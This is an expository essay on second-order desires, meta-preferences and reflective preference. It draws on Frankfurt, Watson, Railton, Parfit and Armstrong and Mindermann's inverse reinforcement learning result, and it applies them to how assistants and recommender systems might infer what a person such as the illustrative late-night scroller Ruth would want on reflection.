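# Second-order desires and meta-preferences as evidence of what people want on reflection

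## Wanting, wanting to want, and preferences about preferences

People have desires about their own desires. A woman scrolling through short videos in bed past midnight wants to see the next one, but she also wishes she did not want to. Her wish is a second-order desire, which is a desire to have or not to have another desire. Second-order desires are a kind of meta-preference, a broader term for any preference about one's own preferences, including how they should change and how to settle conflicts among them.

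Philosophers discussed these attitudes in debates about free will, but AI researchers have a more practical interest in them. The software that picks the next video learns mostly from what users watch, which suggests that the woman (call her Ruth) wants more videos at one in the morning. If she would want something else after thinking it over, her wish may be one of the few signs of it.

### Frankfurt's three addicts

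The philosopher Harry Frankfurt's 1971 paper *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* drew the distinctions that most later work uses. A first-order desire is a desire for something other than one's own desires, such as a cigarette, and a second-order desire is a desire about a first-order desire. Frankfurt used "want" broadly, so that someone can want a thing without feeling anything, without knowing that she wants it, or while sincerely believing that she does not. He applied this to second-order desires too, so Ruth could be mistaken about whether she wants to be rid of her craving, just as she could be mistaken about the craving.

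Some second-order desires concern what a person will actually do, but a person can also want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. Frankfurt's example is a physician who treats narcotics addicts and thinks he would help them better if he knew what their craving was like. He wants to desire the drug but does not want to take it, and he may even arrange things beforehand so that he cannot. It would be wrong to infer that he wants the drug because he wants to want it.

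A second-order volition is a stronger kind of second-order desire, in which a person wants a particular first-order desire to be the one that moves them to act. Frankfurt describes a man who wants to be driven by his desire to concentrate on his work. He must already want to concentrate, or there would be no such desire to drive him. Likewise, if Ruth wants her desire for sleep to be what moves her, she already wants to sleep, and her wish to stop scrolling comes on top of an ordinary conflict between wanting to sleep and wanting to scroll.

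Frankfurt's best-known cases are three drug addicts with the same physiological condition, all of whom give in to the craving every time. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and tries everything he can think of to overcome it. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and he has a second-order volition to act on the desire to refrain. The willing addict is delighted with his condition and would take steps to restore the craving if it began to fade. The third addict is what Frankfurt calls a wanton, a being with first-order desires but no second-order volitions. He too may want both to take the drug and to refrain, but he doesn't care which desire he acts on. He may plan cleverly and carefully how to get his next dose, but he never asks whether he wants to be driven by this craving. Frankfurt counts all nonhuman animals and very young children as wantons, and he thinks adults are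 wanton some of the time.

A record of drug-taking alone would look the same for all three men. They differ in their attitude to the craving and in what else it leads them to do, such as struggling against the drug or trying to keep the habit going.

Frankfurt devised the cases to argue about freedom and responsibility. Sripada (2017), in *Frankfurt's Unwilling and Willing Addicts*, points out that the willing and unwilling addicts both lack control over what they do but differ in whether their actions express their selves, which makes the pair useful for testing theories of responsibility. The pair is less obviously useful for working out what someone would want on reflection, because the unwilling addict sides with one of his desires but nothing in the story shows that he has thought hard about it. Frankfurt concedes in a footnote that a person may be "capricious and irresponsible" in forming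 second-order volitions, which express evaluations only in the sense that they are preferences. He also grants that people can be ambivalent or deceive themselves about their second-order desires, and that the series has no natural end, since one can always ask whether a person wants to want what she wants to want. He answers that a decisive commitment makes the further questions pointless. Philosophers have disputed ever since whether the higher-order desire has any authority over the lower one.

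### Four kinds of meta-preference

According to *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022), psychologists usually define a desire as having a single object and a preference as a comparison between alternatives. Ruth desires the next video, and at that hour she prefers it to sleep. Her preferences about her own preferences can take at least four forms, which can conflict.

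A person can approve or disapprove of a desire she has now. Approving of one's own desires, habits or ways of deciding is called endorsement, and people often withhold it. Franklin and colleagues give the example of people who notice sexist or racist instincts in themselves and wish they didn't have them. Ashton and Franklin (2022) classify the possibilities by whether a person likes or dislikes a thing and whether she likes or dislikes having that attitude, in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*.

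| | Likes the thing | Dislikes the thing |
|---|---|---|
| Likes having that attitude | Righteous pleasure | Righteous hatred |
| Dislikes having that attitude | Guilty pleasure | Guilty hatred |

Ashton and Franklin's example of a guilty pleasure is a film that someone enjoys but wishes he didn't. Their example of a guilty hatred is a dislike of exercise in someone who dislikes that about himself. Ruth's scrolling is a guilty pleasure. If she loathes gossip and is glad that she does, that is a righteous hatred. Her viewing history helps place her in the table's columns (what she likes) but hardly helps with its rows (how she feels about liking it), because someone who watches the same videos with a clear conscience could leave the same history. Ashton and Franklin ask, but don't answer, whether guilty and untroubled viewers of the same material also differ in what else they like. If they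 do, a large enough record of behaviour might separate them. The table also doesn't record how strong a feeling is, so faint embarrassment about a beloved film and real despair about a compulsion go in the same cell.

A wish about one's future desires is a slightly different attitude, which Ashton and Franklin call a conative preference. One of them dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, because he feels he is missing out on a whole cuisine. They note that a guilty pleasure need not come with such a preference. A man can be embarrassed by his taste in films without planning, or even wishing, to lose it. So Ruth's discomfort tonight does not show that she wants to find the videos dull, though she may well want that too.

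People also have preferences about what may change their preferences, called preference-change preferences. Ashton and Franklin suggest that people generally welcome self-development, in which they change their own tastes by gaining knowledge or experience. They contrast this with manipulation, in which an outside party changes those tastes deliberately and without permission. Ruth might be pleased if she lost interest in the videos because she had taken up novels, but angry if she learned that the phone's maker had quietly made the videos less appealing, even though she would end up with the same desires either way. Franklin and colleagues make the same point about subliminal techniques, drawing on an argument that people whose preferences were changed this way cannot properly understand why they have them.

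Finally, Franklin and colleagues describe people as having preferences about which of two conflicting preferences should win, and how much to give up for it. Ruth could hold both the rule "Long-term goals beat momentary pleasures" and the rule "On weekends, do whatever you feel like." Many people also seem to want their ethical views to be consistent with each other. Franklin and colleagues classify this as a third-order preference because it governs how second-order preferences should fit together. They add in a note that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong first-order preference, but they leave open how to balance the two.

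### What a person would want on reflection

Economists infer revealed preferences from what people choose and learn stated preferences by asking them. Ruth's use of her phone reveals a preference for videos over sleep, but at breakfast she states the opposite. Both kinds of evidence have familiar defects. Choices depend on which options are available, and people do not always choose rationally. Answers shift with the wording of the question, and some are dishonest. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, connects the mismatch between stated and revealed preferences to an old finding in social psychology, the attitude-behaviour gap, and observes that someone may act against one value because she is trading it off against another. Li also cites two decision experiments in which about half the participants chose in ways that standard models of rational preference do not allow.

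A reflective preference is what a person would prefer after informed and careful thought. (Li calls a similar idea "ideal preference", but experimenters use that phrase for what people say when asked what they would ideally want, which is a kind of stated preference.) Neither the phone's log nor the remark at breakfast is Ruth's reflective preference. Her second-order desire isn't either, though the two are easy to confuse because both sound like the considered, better-behaved part of her. Her second-order desire is an attitude she has now, while a reflective preference is the result of a process she may never have gone through. If she did go through it, she might conclude that the hour after midnight is the only part of the day that belongs to her, that she sleeps enough anyway, and that her guilt came from a newspaper article about screens. She might also conclude that the guilt was right.

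So the second-order desire can only be evidence of the reflective preference, and its strength depends on how often people have such desires but would not endorse them on reflection. Suppose that 80 percent of late-night scrollers who would prefer sleep on reflection share Ruth's wish, and that 40 percent of those who would be happy to keep scrolling share it too, because feeling vaguely bad about one's phone is so common. Learning that Ruth has the wish then doubles the odds that she would prefer sleep. If the odds were even before, they are now two to one, which is useful but far from conclusive. If the wish were equally common in both groups, it would not be evidence either way, however sincere Ruth was.

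Some second-order desires would clearly not survive reflection. The LessWrong forum discussion *wanting to want* concerns a man who was brought up to believe that homosexuality is wrong, and who desperately wants not to desire his male neighbour. One suggestion in the thread is that he really wants to do the right thing but has a false belief about what that is. If he lost that belief, the conflict would end. He may feel his second-order desire more intensely than Ruth feels hers, but it is still a poor guide to what he would want with better information.

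A person can also have the reflective preference without the second-order desire. Ruth's brother scrolls just as late as she does and has never thought about it, but there may still be a fact about what he would prefer if he did.

Ashton and Franklin, following the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, offer the greater stability of meta-preferences as one reason to give them some weight. Passing a fast-food restaurant can change what someone wants to eat right now without changing her wish to be healthy, though a serious illness might change that wish too. Stability helps if the alternative is a craving that passes within the hour, but it doesn't show that the meta-preference is well founded, since the man in the LessWrong thread may have had his wish for decades.

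Meta-preferences also complicate the definition of idealised preference, which usually requires rational reflection, full information, enough time and no pressure. Franklin and colleagues argue that these requirements are themselves meta-preferences. Some people feel that their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives, and such a person could reasonably refuse to let a calm, fully briefed version of herself decide what she really wants. If that is right, we need to know some of Ruth's meta-preferences before we can say which process of reflection counts for her, let alone what it would yield.

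### Assistance games

An assistance game, also known by the older name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is a mathematical model in which a machine helps a person whose goals it must infer. In the version in *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), a human and an assistant act in the same environment and receive the same reward at each step, $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, where $s$ is the state of the environment, $a^H$ and $a^R$ are the human's and assistant's actions, and $\theta$ is a reward parameter representing what the person wants. The human knows $\theta$, but the assistant has only a prior distribution over its possible values and the history of the game so far, so it has to treat the human's actions as clues. Laidlaw and colleagues built such a game in Minecraft, where $\theta$ is the plan of a house, one of about $10^{400}$ possible plans, and each correct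 block that either player places or removes earns a point. In one episode, the assistant built the walls too high. After the human broke a single block, the assistant worked out the right height and removed the rest. With real players, the assistant substantially reduced the number of actions they needed to finish a house.

The mathematics leaves open what sort of wanting $\theta$ describes. Laidlaw and colleagues let it be any information that encodes the shared goal. Suppose Ruth's phone has an assistant of this kind. If $\theta$ is the desire moving her at the moment, every tap is direct evidence about it, and a good assistant loads the videos faster. If $\theta$ is instead her reflective preferences, the assistant does well only if it brings about what she would prefer after informed and careful thought. Her taps are then evidence only to the extent that those preferences influence them,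 and her complaint at breakfast and her wish not to want the videos become evidence too. The computer scientist Stuart Russell made a similarly broad proposal in Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, suggesting that machines learn to predict which life each person would prefer, while treating those predictions as highly uncertain.

The reflective reading is hard to fit to the model, mostly because the model assumes that the human knows $\theta$. This is reasonable for a Minecraft player, who can look at the plan of the house. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) makes the same assumption. In its setup, the human observes her own preference at the start of every round, and the assistant must respond having seen only her action. Ruth doesn't know $\theta$, because she hasn't done the thinking. Whoever builds the assistant therefore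 has to explain how her taps, complaints and wishes depend on preferences she hasn't yet worked out.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes each person by a utility function, which represents her taste, plus random noise in her judgement, so her choices can miss what she values. But the noise averages out to zero and is as likely to push a choice one way as the other, whereas Ruth's trouble is that she chooses the same way every night. An assistant that expected only such noise would attribute the pattern to her taste.

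In Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' model, preferences can change between rounds, but the whole sequence must be fixed before play begins. This excludes an assistant whose own conduct changes what the person wants, which is the situation that preferences about preference change concern. The researchers prove that when preferences can respond to earlier rounds, there are fundamental limits on how well an assistant can learn to help.

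*The Specification Trap* (2025) distinguishes uncertainty about which utility function a person has from the more basic uncertainty about whether she has one. On the reflective reading, she may not. Ruth might choose sleep if she started by thinking about her health, and the videos if she started with how little time she has to herself. In that case there would be no single value of $\theta$ for the assistant to find, even with unlimited evidence about her.

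## Philosophical arguments over whether second-order desires have authority

So far, this report has treated Ruth's wish to be rid of her craving for videos only as evidence of what she would prefer after careful thought. Some philosophers think second-order desires like hers also have authority, meaning that they help determine what a person really wants, what she values or what is good for her. The difference matters most if Ruth has no settled reflective preference to discover, because an authoritative wish could then decide the matter.

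### Three arguments for authority

Frankfurt's 1971 argument is about which desires are a person's own. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A person can have two conflicting desires, and both are hers in the literal sense that they occur in her mind.
2. If she forms a second-order volition, she takes a side. She identifies with one desire and withdraws from the other.
3. If the other desire wins anyway, it moves her against her will, like an outside force.
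4. So what she really wants is what she identifies with, even when the rival desire is stronger.

He went further in his 2004 lectures, published as *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right* (Frankfurt, 2005). Frankfurt thinks a desire gives a person only "a problem", which is whether to identify with the desire or reject it. He disagrees with philosophers who hold that any desire gives her at least a weak reason to satisfy it. He imagines a father who suddenly feels a desire to kill the son he loves. Frankfurt finds it preposterous to say that this father has a weak reason to shoot, outweighed by his reasons for wanting the boy alive. In his view, the desire gives the father no reason to shoot, because the father rejects it. If Ruth rejected her craving as completely, it would likewise give her no reason to satisfy it.

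By this time Frankfurt understood identification as acceptance, which is weaker than endorsement. People can accept a desire "in weary resignation", and they usually accept their desires without noticing.

David Lewis was asking what it is to value something. His paper belongs to a 1989 symposium, *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston, 1989), in which Michael Smith set out a puzzle. Judging an act to be right seems to be a matter of belief, yet it also seems to bring some motivation to do the act, and motivation seems to require a desire. Lewis takes valuing to be a kind of desire and asks which kind:

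1. Valuing is a favourable attitude that can move a person, so it is some sort of desire.
2. It cannot simply be desiring the thing, because a thoughtful addict may desire his high without valuing it.
3. The addict doesn't want to desire the high. He wants to desire an ordinary sober state, and that is what he values.
4. So to value something is to desire to desire it.

This is an account of what people value, and Lewis needed a further step to explain what is valuable. According to the summary published with the online reprint of *Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis, 2009), a thing is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. For Lewis, conditions are ideal when we imagine the thing as fully and vividly as we can. On his theory, Ruth's wish tonight shows what she values tonight, but it is only evidence of what she would value after vividly imagining both kinds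 of evening.

Peter Railton's subject, in two papers of 1986, was what is good for a person. One of his examples is Lonnie, a sick traveller who craves a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated, that milk would make him feel worse and that clear fluids would help. Railton's argument can be put like this:

1. What is good for a person must be something that would appeal to her if she were rational and well informed.
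2. Her actual desires are a poor measure of it, because they may rest on ignorance or mistakes.
3. What her informed self would want for its own life is a poor measure too, because that self is in a different situation. A Ruth who knew how every video ended wouldn't want to watch any of them, but the actual Ruth might still enjoy them.
4. So a person's good is what her informed and rational self would want her actual self to want, given her actual circumstances.

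Ignorance can also leave a person without a desire she would be better off having. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* gives the example of Dave, an unhappy loner who would love having a cat but has never thought of getting one. Dave presumably doesn't wish that he wanted a cat either, so neither his first-order nor his second-order desires indicate that he would love having one.

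Railton's view gives no special standing to anyone's actual second-order desires. The desire that counts is the idealised self's, so although Lonnie might well wish that he wanted even more milk, that wish would not settle what is good for him. Zhuang explains in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* that Railton took facts about a person's good to be natural facts that do not depend on subjective opinion. Presumably, they do not depend on Ruth's opinion of her own desires either.

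Railton's account may not need a second-order desire. Suppose a woman lies awake because she cares so much about falling asleep. Her informed self would want her to care less about it, so Railton's formula, read literally, implies that sleep is not good for her. A natural repair is to ask what her informed self would want to happen to her instead of what it would want her to want. This gives the right answer about sleep, but it keeps only the requirement that she be informed and drops the second-order desire.

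### Watson's objection and Frankfurt's later answers

Of these arguments, only Frankfurt's gives a person's present second-order volition authority over what she really wants. Four years later, Gary Watson objected in *Free Agency* (1975) that a second-order volition is itself simply a desire, so to add one to a conflict is "just to increase the number of contenders". Watson asks why someone couldn't be a wanton about her second-order desires too. Suppose Ruth wishes she didn't want the videos but also wants to stay the kind of person who enjoys silly things. If she doesn't care which wish prevails, neither seems more truly hers. A third-order desire would raise the same question, and so on without end.

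Watson found Frankfurt's 1971 appeal to decisive commitment arbitrary. If a person's commitment is just a refusal to consider any more levels of desire, it does not explain why the level where she stops has any special relation to her. And if acts of commitment are what matter, she could commit to courses of action instead, which requires no second-order desires.

*Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* (Peeters, 2016) traces Frankfurt's later attempts to explain identification. In "Identification and Wholeheartedness", Frankfurt conceded that his talk of decisive commitment had been "terribly obscure" and compared a person who makes such a commitment to someone checking a sum. She could recheck it forever, but it is reasonable to stop once she has no doubts and expects any further check to agree. Roughly, a person is wholehearted when she has no unresolved conflict about her desires.

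This is a good answer to the charge of arbitrariness. But further checks can agree and still be wrong, since someone who misremembers seven times eight will get the same wrong total every time. The comparison also changes why Ruth's wish has authority. The wish now matters because more reflection would leave it in place, which is close to saying that it matters because it matches her reflective preference.

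Holton (2009) also notes in *Identification*, a set of lecture notes, that conflicts between desires are unlike sums. Frankfurt relies on a decision to embrace one desire and outlaw its rival, and Holton asks what happens if such decisions run in a circle. Suppose Ruth sides with sleep over videos, videos over a novel, and the novel over sleep. If she permanently rejects the losing desire in each pair, the one that remains depends on which pair she happened to consider first, so she could end up wholehearted about any of the three.

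Frankfurt's last answer, in "The Faintest Passion", was that identifying with a desire consists in being satisfied with it. A person is satisfied with a desire when she has no tendency to change her condition. Since satisfaction is an absence and not another attitude, she doesn't need a further attitude to approve of it, and the regress never starts. However, Peeters cites the philosopher David Velleman's point that depression can produce the same absence, and adds that boredom and laziness can too. Ruth might have no urge to change because she is too tired to mind. Frankfurt required that the person not be "wantonly unselfconscious", but Peeters doubts that a mere absence can involve the reflection this seems to demand.

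Some of this criticism may miss Frankfurt's aim. *The Passivity of Self-Satisfaction* partly defends him on these grounds, arguing that critics who look for a normative foundation often overlook that he was trying to describe how people avoid being passive about what they care about. Scanlon (2002), in *Reasons and Passions*, likewise finds that Frankfurt's interest moved over twenty-five years from moral responsibility towards an ideal of psychic health. A person at peace with her desires may be healthy in this sense. But she could be at peace with a desire that rests on a false belief, so her peace of mind does not show what she would want if she knew better.

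Frankfurt's later answers stop the regress, but they replace the second-order desire with something else as the source of authority. They also leave open where the second-order desire came from. Watson (1982), in *Free Will*, asks whether the citizens of *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a society that conditions its members from birth, might have second-order volitions that govern what they do. In his 2004 lectures Frankfurt in effect accepted this. He thought that a person's present effort to manage herself is what counts, whatever caused her to be as she is. That may be defensible as a view about responsibility, but it is much less attractive as a way of finding out what the citizens would want if they understood what had happened to them. Watson conceded that his own theory had the same gap.

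Watson starts from the observation that people usually ask what is worth doing before they ask which of their desires should win. Ruth judges that a clear head tomorrow is worth more than another hour of videos. This judgement makes her want to sleep, and the same considerations make her want that desire to prevail. On this view, her second-order volition is a by-product of her values and has no authority of its own. It may still be good evidence of those values, since they produced it.

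A second-order desire is weaker evidence of what someone wants on reflection when it has causes other than their values. Watson describes someone brought up to believe that divorce is always wrong, who is still averse to it though he sees no justification for staying married. Watson thinks this aversion rests only on upbringing and is not a value, even though the man may say "divorce is wicked" and feel guilty. For Watson, a person's values are the principles and ends they would put forward, in a calm moment and without deceiving themselves, as defining a good and defensible life.

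### Huckleberry Finn and other disowned motives

In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck travels down the Mississippi with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Huck has absorbed the morality of the slave states, so he sees helping Jim as robbing Jim's owner and feels guilty about it. He sets out to turn Jim in, but when two men looking for runaways question him, he can't go through with it and lies to protect Jim. Afterwards he despises himself for his weakness. He disowns the sympathy that moved him and wishes he had been able to act on his conscience.

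In a 1974 essay, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett treated this as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality, in which Huck has reasons to follow his conscience and only feelings against it. Bennett concluded that people should let their sympathies correct their principles, though he didn't think sympathy should always prevail. Nomy Arpaly argued instead, in her 2003 book *Unprincipled Virtue*, that Huck's sympathy responds to good reasons that he cannot state. While spending time with Jim, Huck has noticed that Jim hopes and worries much as he does, and has come to see him as a person. Arpaly therefore thinks that Huck's reluctance is not a whim, and that he deserves praise for acting on it even though he believes he is doing wrong.

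Like Frankfurt's unwilling addict, Huck acts on a desire he does not want to act on. Most people would side with the addict's second-order volition against his craving, but with Huck's sympathy against his second-order volition, so the order of the desires cannot explain both verdicts.

Frankfurt's defenders could reply that their account is about which motive Huck identifies with, and that his sympathy may be the better motive even if he does not identify with it. This is consistent, but it means that what a person identifies with can differ from what he would want if he thought well. Another possible reply, borrowed from Watson, is that Huck's conscience is merely a product of his upbringing, like the aversion to divorce. But the man in Watson's example sees no justification for his aversion, whereas Huck would probably defend returning Jim even in a cool moment, because it is the only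 moral view he knows how to put into words.

Railton's test seems to handle the case better. A Huck who fully understood what slavery does to Jim, and saw through the excuses for it, would presumably want the actual Huck to keep his sympathy. This assumes that understanding the facts would change his moral outlook.

This doesn't make disowned feelings generally wiser than considered judgements. A father who can't bear to hold his screaming child still for an injection is also moved by sympathy against his better judgement, but his judgement is right.

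A second-order desire can come from a wish to look good. Peeters adapts one of Frankfurt's examples into a story about a student who envies a rival's better grade. The student disowns his envy, identifies with a desire to congratulate the rival and acts on it. Peeters suspects that the student is mainly choosing how he would like other people, and himself, to see him. Velleman raises a related objection about the Rat Man, a patient of Freud's who both loved and hated his father but acknowledged only the love. Velleman argued that the man became ill because he tried to cut himself off from his hatred, and that Frankfurt recommends a similar effort as the cure for ambivalence. Frankfurt replied that repression hides a desire from the person who has it, whereas identification does not require him to hide anything. This reply answers the objection about the Rat Man but not the one about the student,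 who may be aware of his envy and still misdescribe what he cares about.

Scanlon argues that reflective and unreflective attitudes both belong to a person. He imagines a husband who is sure that his wife's interests matter but always has to remind himself of them when he makes plans. His wife might appreciate the effort and still reasonably wish that it weren't necessary. Scanlon thinks the balance differs between relationships, since strangers mostly need us to control our reactions, while friends and lovers also care what the reactions are. By the same reasoning, Ruth's pull towards the videos is part of her even if she disapproves of it. Anyone trying to work out what she would want on reflection should therefore ask what the pull is about.

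### Parfit's preferences over whole lives

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) asks what makes someone's life go best. If the answer depends on whether she gets what she wants, there are at least two ways to work it out. A summative theory adds up her desires, so that each fulfilled desire improves her life in proportion to its strength and each frustrated one makes it worse. A global theory counts only her preferences about her life as a whole, or about some part of it considered as a whole.

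Parfit imagines an offer to make you addicted to a drug. You would wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for an injection, which you would always have at hand. The injection would give you no pleasure and do you no harm. The desire wouldn't be unpleasant if you satisfied it promptly, and the rest of your life would go on as before. Over forty years you would have and fulfil about 14,600 very strong desires, so on the summative theory the addiction would greatly improve your life. Hardly anyone would accept the offer. For the same reason, the summative theory would favor an app that gave Ruth a new craving every night and then satisfied it.

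A summative theorist can reply that the count should include most people's desire not to be addicts. But thousands of cravings for the drug easily outnumber that one desire. If the desire is counted again every morning, it still has to be stronger than the craving, which is extremely strong by stipulation. The global theory gets the expected answer more directly, because someone who compares the two lives prefers the one without the drug.

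A global preference is about a whole life or a long stretch of one, while a second-order desire is about another desire. The two are easy to confuse because the drug case involves a desire that people would rather not have. If Ruth compares a decade with more novels to a decade with more videos and prefers the novels, she has a global preference, even if she has never thought about her desires. Her wish at one in the morning to stop wanting the next video is a second-order desire, but it may concern only that night. The two can conflict. She might want to be free of the craving because she has a meeting at eight, and still prefer, when she thinks about her life as a whole, to keep her idle late nights.

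A global preference, which compares whole lives, lets a person weigh the benefits and harms of a habit together, but forming one takes more imagination. A person may have no preference for a life with a cat, and someone who compares whole lives after a sleepless night may do it badly.

### Strict priority or added force

Suppose Ruth prefers watching videos to sleeping tonight but would rather have the opposite preference. In a 2011 paper on instrumental rationality, which concerns how well people's actions serve their ends, the philosopher Donald Bruckner argued that second-order preferences bear on an action only if the action helps to change or maintain first-order preferences. He rejected the view that a second-order preference like Ruth's takes strict priority, so that she should sleep no matter how much she prefers the videos. He also rejected the more modest view that it adds some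 weight in favor of sleep, which a strong enough preference for videos could outweigh.

Ruth's second-order preference is to lose her preference for scrolling. If she puts the phone away and lies there longing for it, she still prefers scrolling. A month of good novels might rid her of that preference. So her second-order preference gives her a reason to buy the novels, but not much reason to stop scrolling tonight, unless stopping would weaken the habit.

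Strict priority also gives too much power to second-order preferences that are trivial or misguided. In A. C. W. Bethel's example, a man wants a Porsche and wants not to want it, but decides he should try to get rid of the second-order desire because it is spoiling his fun. Bruckner distinguishes a mere second-order preference from a fully reflective judgement about a first-order preference. The man has both, and his reflective judgement goes against his second-order preference.

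Bruckner proposes putting second-order preferences into the same ranking as everything else a person prefers. For example, Ruth could rank combinations of what she does and what she prefers. She might put sleeping and preferring to sleep first, then watching and preferring to watch, and then sleeping while preferring to watch. She can't change her preference for watching tonight, so the top option is unavailable and she watches, but she could work towards it over the next year. Watching tonight is therefore compatible with a sincere wish to be different.

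Bruckner's view fits second-order desires in general better than it fits second-order volitions. Ruth may want her desire for sleep to be the one she acts on tonight. If she goes to bed because of that desire, she satisfies the volition even though the craving persists, so someone who thinks volitions add force could call hers an extra reason to go to bed. But if Watson is right, the volition usually comes from the same considerations as the desire to sleep, and giving it extra weight counts them twice. It would add something new only if it had another basis, such as Ruth's dislike of letting her phone control her evenings.

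### Better and worse guides to reflective preference

Watson's account suggests that a second-order desire is most useful as evidence when it comes from a person's judgement of what is worth doing. One way to check this is to see whether the desire responds to relevant information. In the earlier example, 80 percent of the scrollers who would prefer sleep on reflection had Ruth's wish, compared with 40 percent of the others, so having the wish doubled the odds that a scroller would prefer sleep on reflection. Suppose each group has 100 people, and everyone with the wish learns that a newspaper scare about screens was false. If 60 of the 80 in the first group keep the wish but only 10 of the 40 in the second do, a wish that survives the news multiplies the original odds by six. A wish that disappears lowers them by a third, since 20 people in the first group and 30 in the second lose it. The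 figures are invented, but they show how much checking the basis of a second-order desire can change its value as evidence.

It also matters whether a person objects to the thing she desires or to the desire itself. Frankfurt's physician wants to desire the drug so that he can understand his patients, and the woman with insomnia would be better off wanting sleep less. Neither case shows what the person thinks of the drug or of sleep. Someone could ask Ruth whether she would still regret the hour of videos if the craving had never bothered her. If she says the hour itself would be fine, her wish not to crave the videos is weak evidence that she would rather sleep.

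Watson notes that some desires temporarily change what a person is inclined to call worthwhile, and that she judges differently both before and after. Ruth's opinion at one in the morning may be distorted in this way, and tiredness may affect her opinion at breakfast. A wish she has at both times, and in the afternoon as well, is better evidence than one that comes and goes with her mood. Even a lasting wish can be ill-founded, so we also need to know how she came to have it and whether she would keep it if she knew this. If she mentions it only in company, it may have more to do with how she wants to appear.

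If Ruth never complained about the videos, that would be weak evidence that she endorsed them. On Frankfurt's later view, people accept most of their desires by default and some of the rest out of resignation, so we should expect many people who would object if they thought about it to stay silent.

Huck's case is a reason to examine the disowned desire as well. His sympathy grew as he got to know Jim, which suggests it was a response to something real. If Ruth will watch whatever comes next, on any night and in any mood, her craving shows little such responsiveness. But if it is strongest after days when she has had no time to herself, it may reflect a need she overlooked in forming her second-order desire.

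## What behaviour leaves undetermined and what statements add

Most of these checks involve asking Ruth questions. Replacing a month of late nights with a ten-year record of everything she does would not remove the need for her answers. Machine-learning researchers use the term inverse reinforcement learning for working out what an agent is trying to achieve from what it does. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that behaviour alone cannot settle what a person wants, however much of it an observer has seen.

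### Goals and planners

Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as a reward function and a planner. The reward function, $R$, represents her goals by giving every action in every situation a score between −1 and 1. The planner, $p$, takes a reward function and returns a policy, which is a list of what she does in every situation. All her skill, foresight, bias and weakness of will belong to the planner. The pair $(p, R)$ is compatible with her behaviour when $p(R) = \pi$, where $\pi$ is her actual policy.

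They then assume the best case for the observer, that he already knows $\pi$ in full. He can predict what Ruth would do with a flat battery, a sick child or a better book, so watching her for longer would teach him nothing. He still can't rule out any reward function, because every $R$ can be paired with a planner that returns $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives. The pair is compatible, and it describes a Ruth who would behave exactly as she does no matter what she wanted. This hypothesis is silly, but it predicts all her actions correctly.

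Inverse reinforcement learning has other ambiguities that are less troublesome. Doubling every reward makes no difference to what a person should do. Two goals that lead to the same behaviour in one environment may lead to different behaviour in another, so an observer can often separate them by watching the person in more environments. But this assumes that she pursues her goals optimally. If she might be irrational in some unknown way, watching her in more environments may not help.

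The ambiguity can also lead someone trying to help Ruth to serve her badly. A policy's regret is how far it falls short of the best policy, measured by the person's true reward function. Using an earlier theorem about corrupted reward signals, Armstrong and Mindermann show that for any policy an assistant follows, there is a reward function under which that policy has at least half the greatest possible regret. An assistant that assumes nothing about Ruth's rationality can't rule out that reward function.

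Three of the compatible pairs are especially easy to construct.

| Planner | Reward function | Ruth, on this account |
|---|---|---|
| Returns her actual policy whatever the goal | 0 for everything | Wants nothing and acts as she does anyway |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Wants exactly what she does at every moment |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Hates everything she does and always picks the worst option |

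The middle row is what revealed preference becomes if an observer never allows for a mistake.

### Why simplicity does not pick out the right pair

Infinitely many curves pass through any set of points, and scientists usually deal with this sort of ambiguity by preferring a simple curve to a complicated one. Armstrong and Mindermann ask whether the same preference would eliminate the silly accounts of Ruth. They measure the complexity of an object by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, which they regard as the most general formal version of Occam's razor. Their argument has four steps:

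1. Any compatible pair contains enough information to produce the policy, because one can simply run the planner on the reward function. So no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy.
2. A short addition to a program for the policy turns it into a program for any of the three pairs in the table. So those pairs are hardly more complex than the policy.
3. The three pairs are therefore among the simplest that fit.
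4. For any pair $(p, R)$, the pair $(-p, -R)$ fits equally well, where $-p$ does with a reward function what $p$ would do with its negative. Two minus signs add almost nothing to a program, so every sensible account of a person has an opposite of about the same complexity.

The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the right answer has the shortest code. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by assuming a language that can briefly express operations like changing a sign or finding a maximum.

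They also conjecture that the sensible account of a human being is more complex than the silly ones, because it has to specify each bias in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of the participants would have to include that difference. People also disagree about which behaviour is irrational, so choosing one account means adding information that the behaviour doesn't contain.

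The conjecture could be wrong. Perhaps the shortest way to describe everything Ruth does is to list what she wants and how she falls short of it, much as the shortest description of a chess player's moves may mention that she is trying to win. In that case the sensible account would be about as simple as the silly ones, but no simpler. The fourth step doesn't depend on the conjecture, so an observer still couldn't use simplicity to tell whether Ruth likes the videos or loathes them.

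The observer needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what goals people are likely to have and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Everybody makes such assumptions, which is why nobody who sees Ruth laughing at a video concludes that she hates it and perversely seeks out what she hates.

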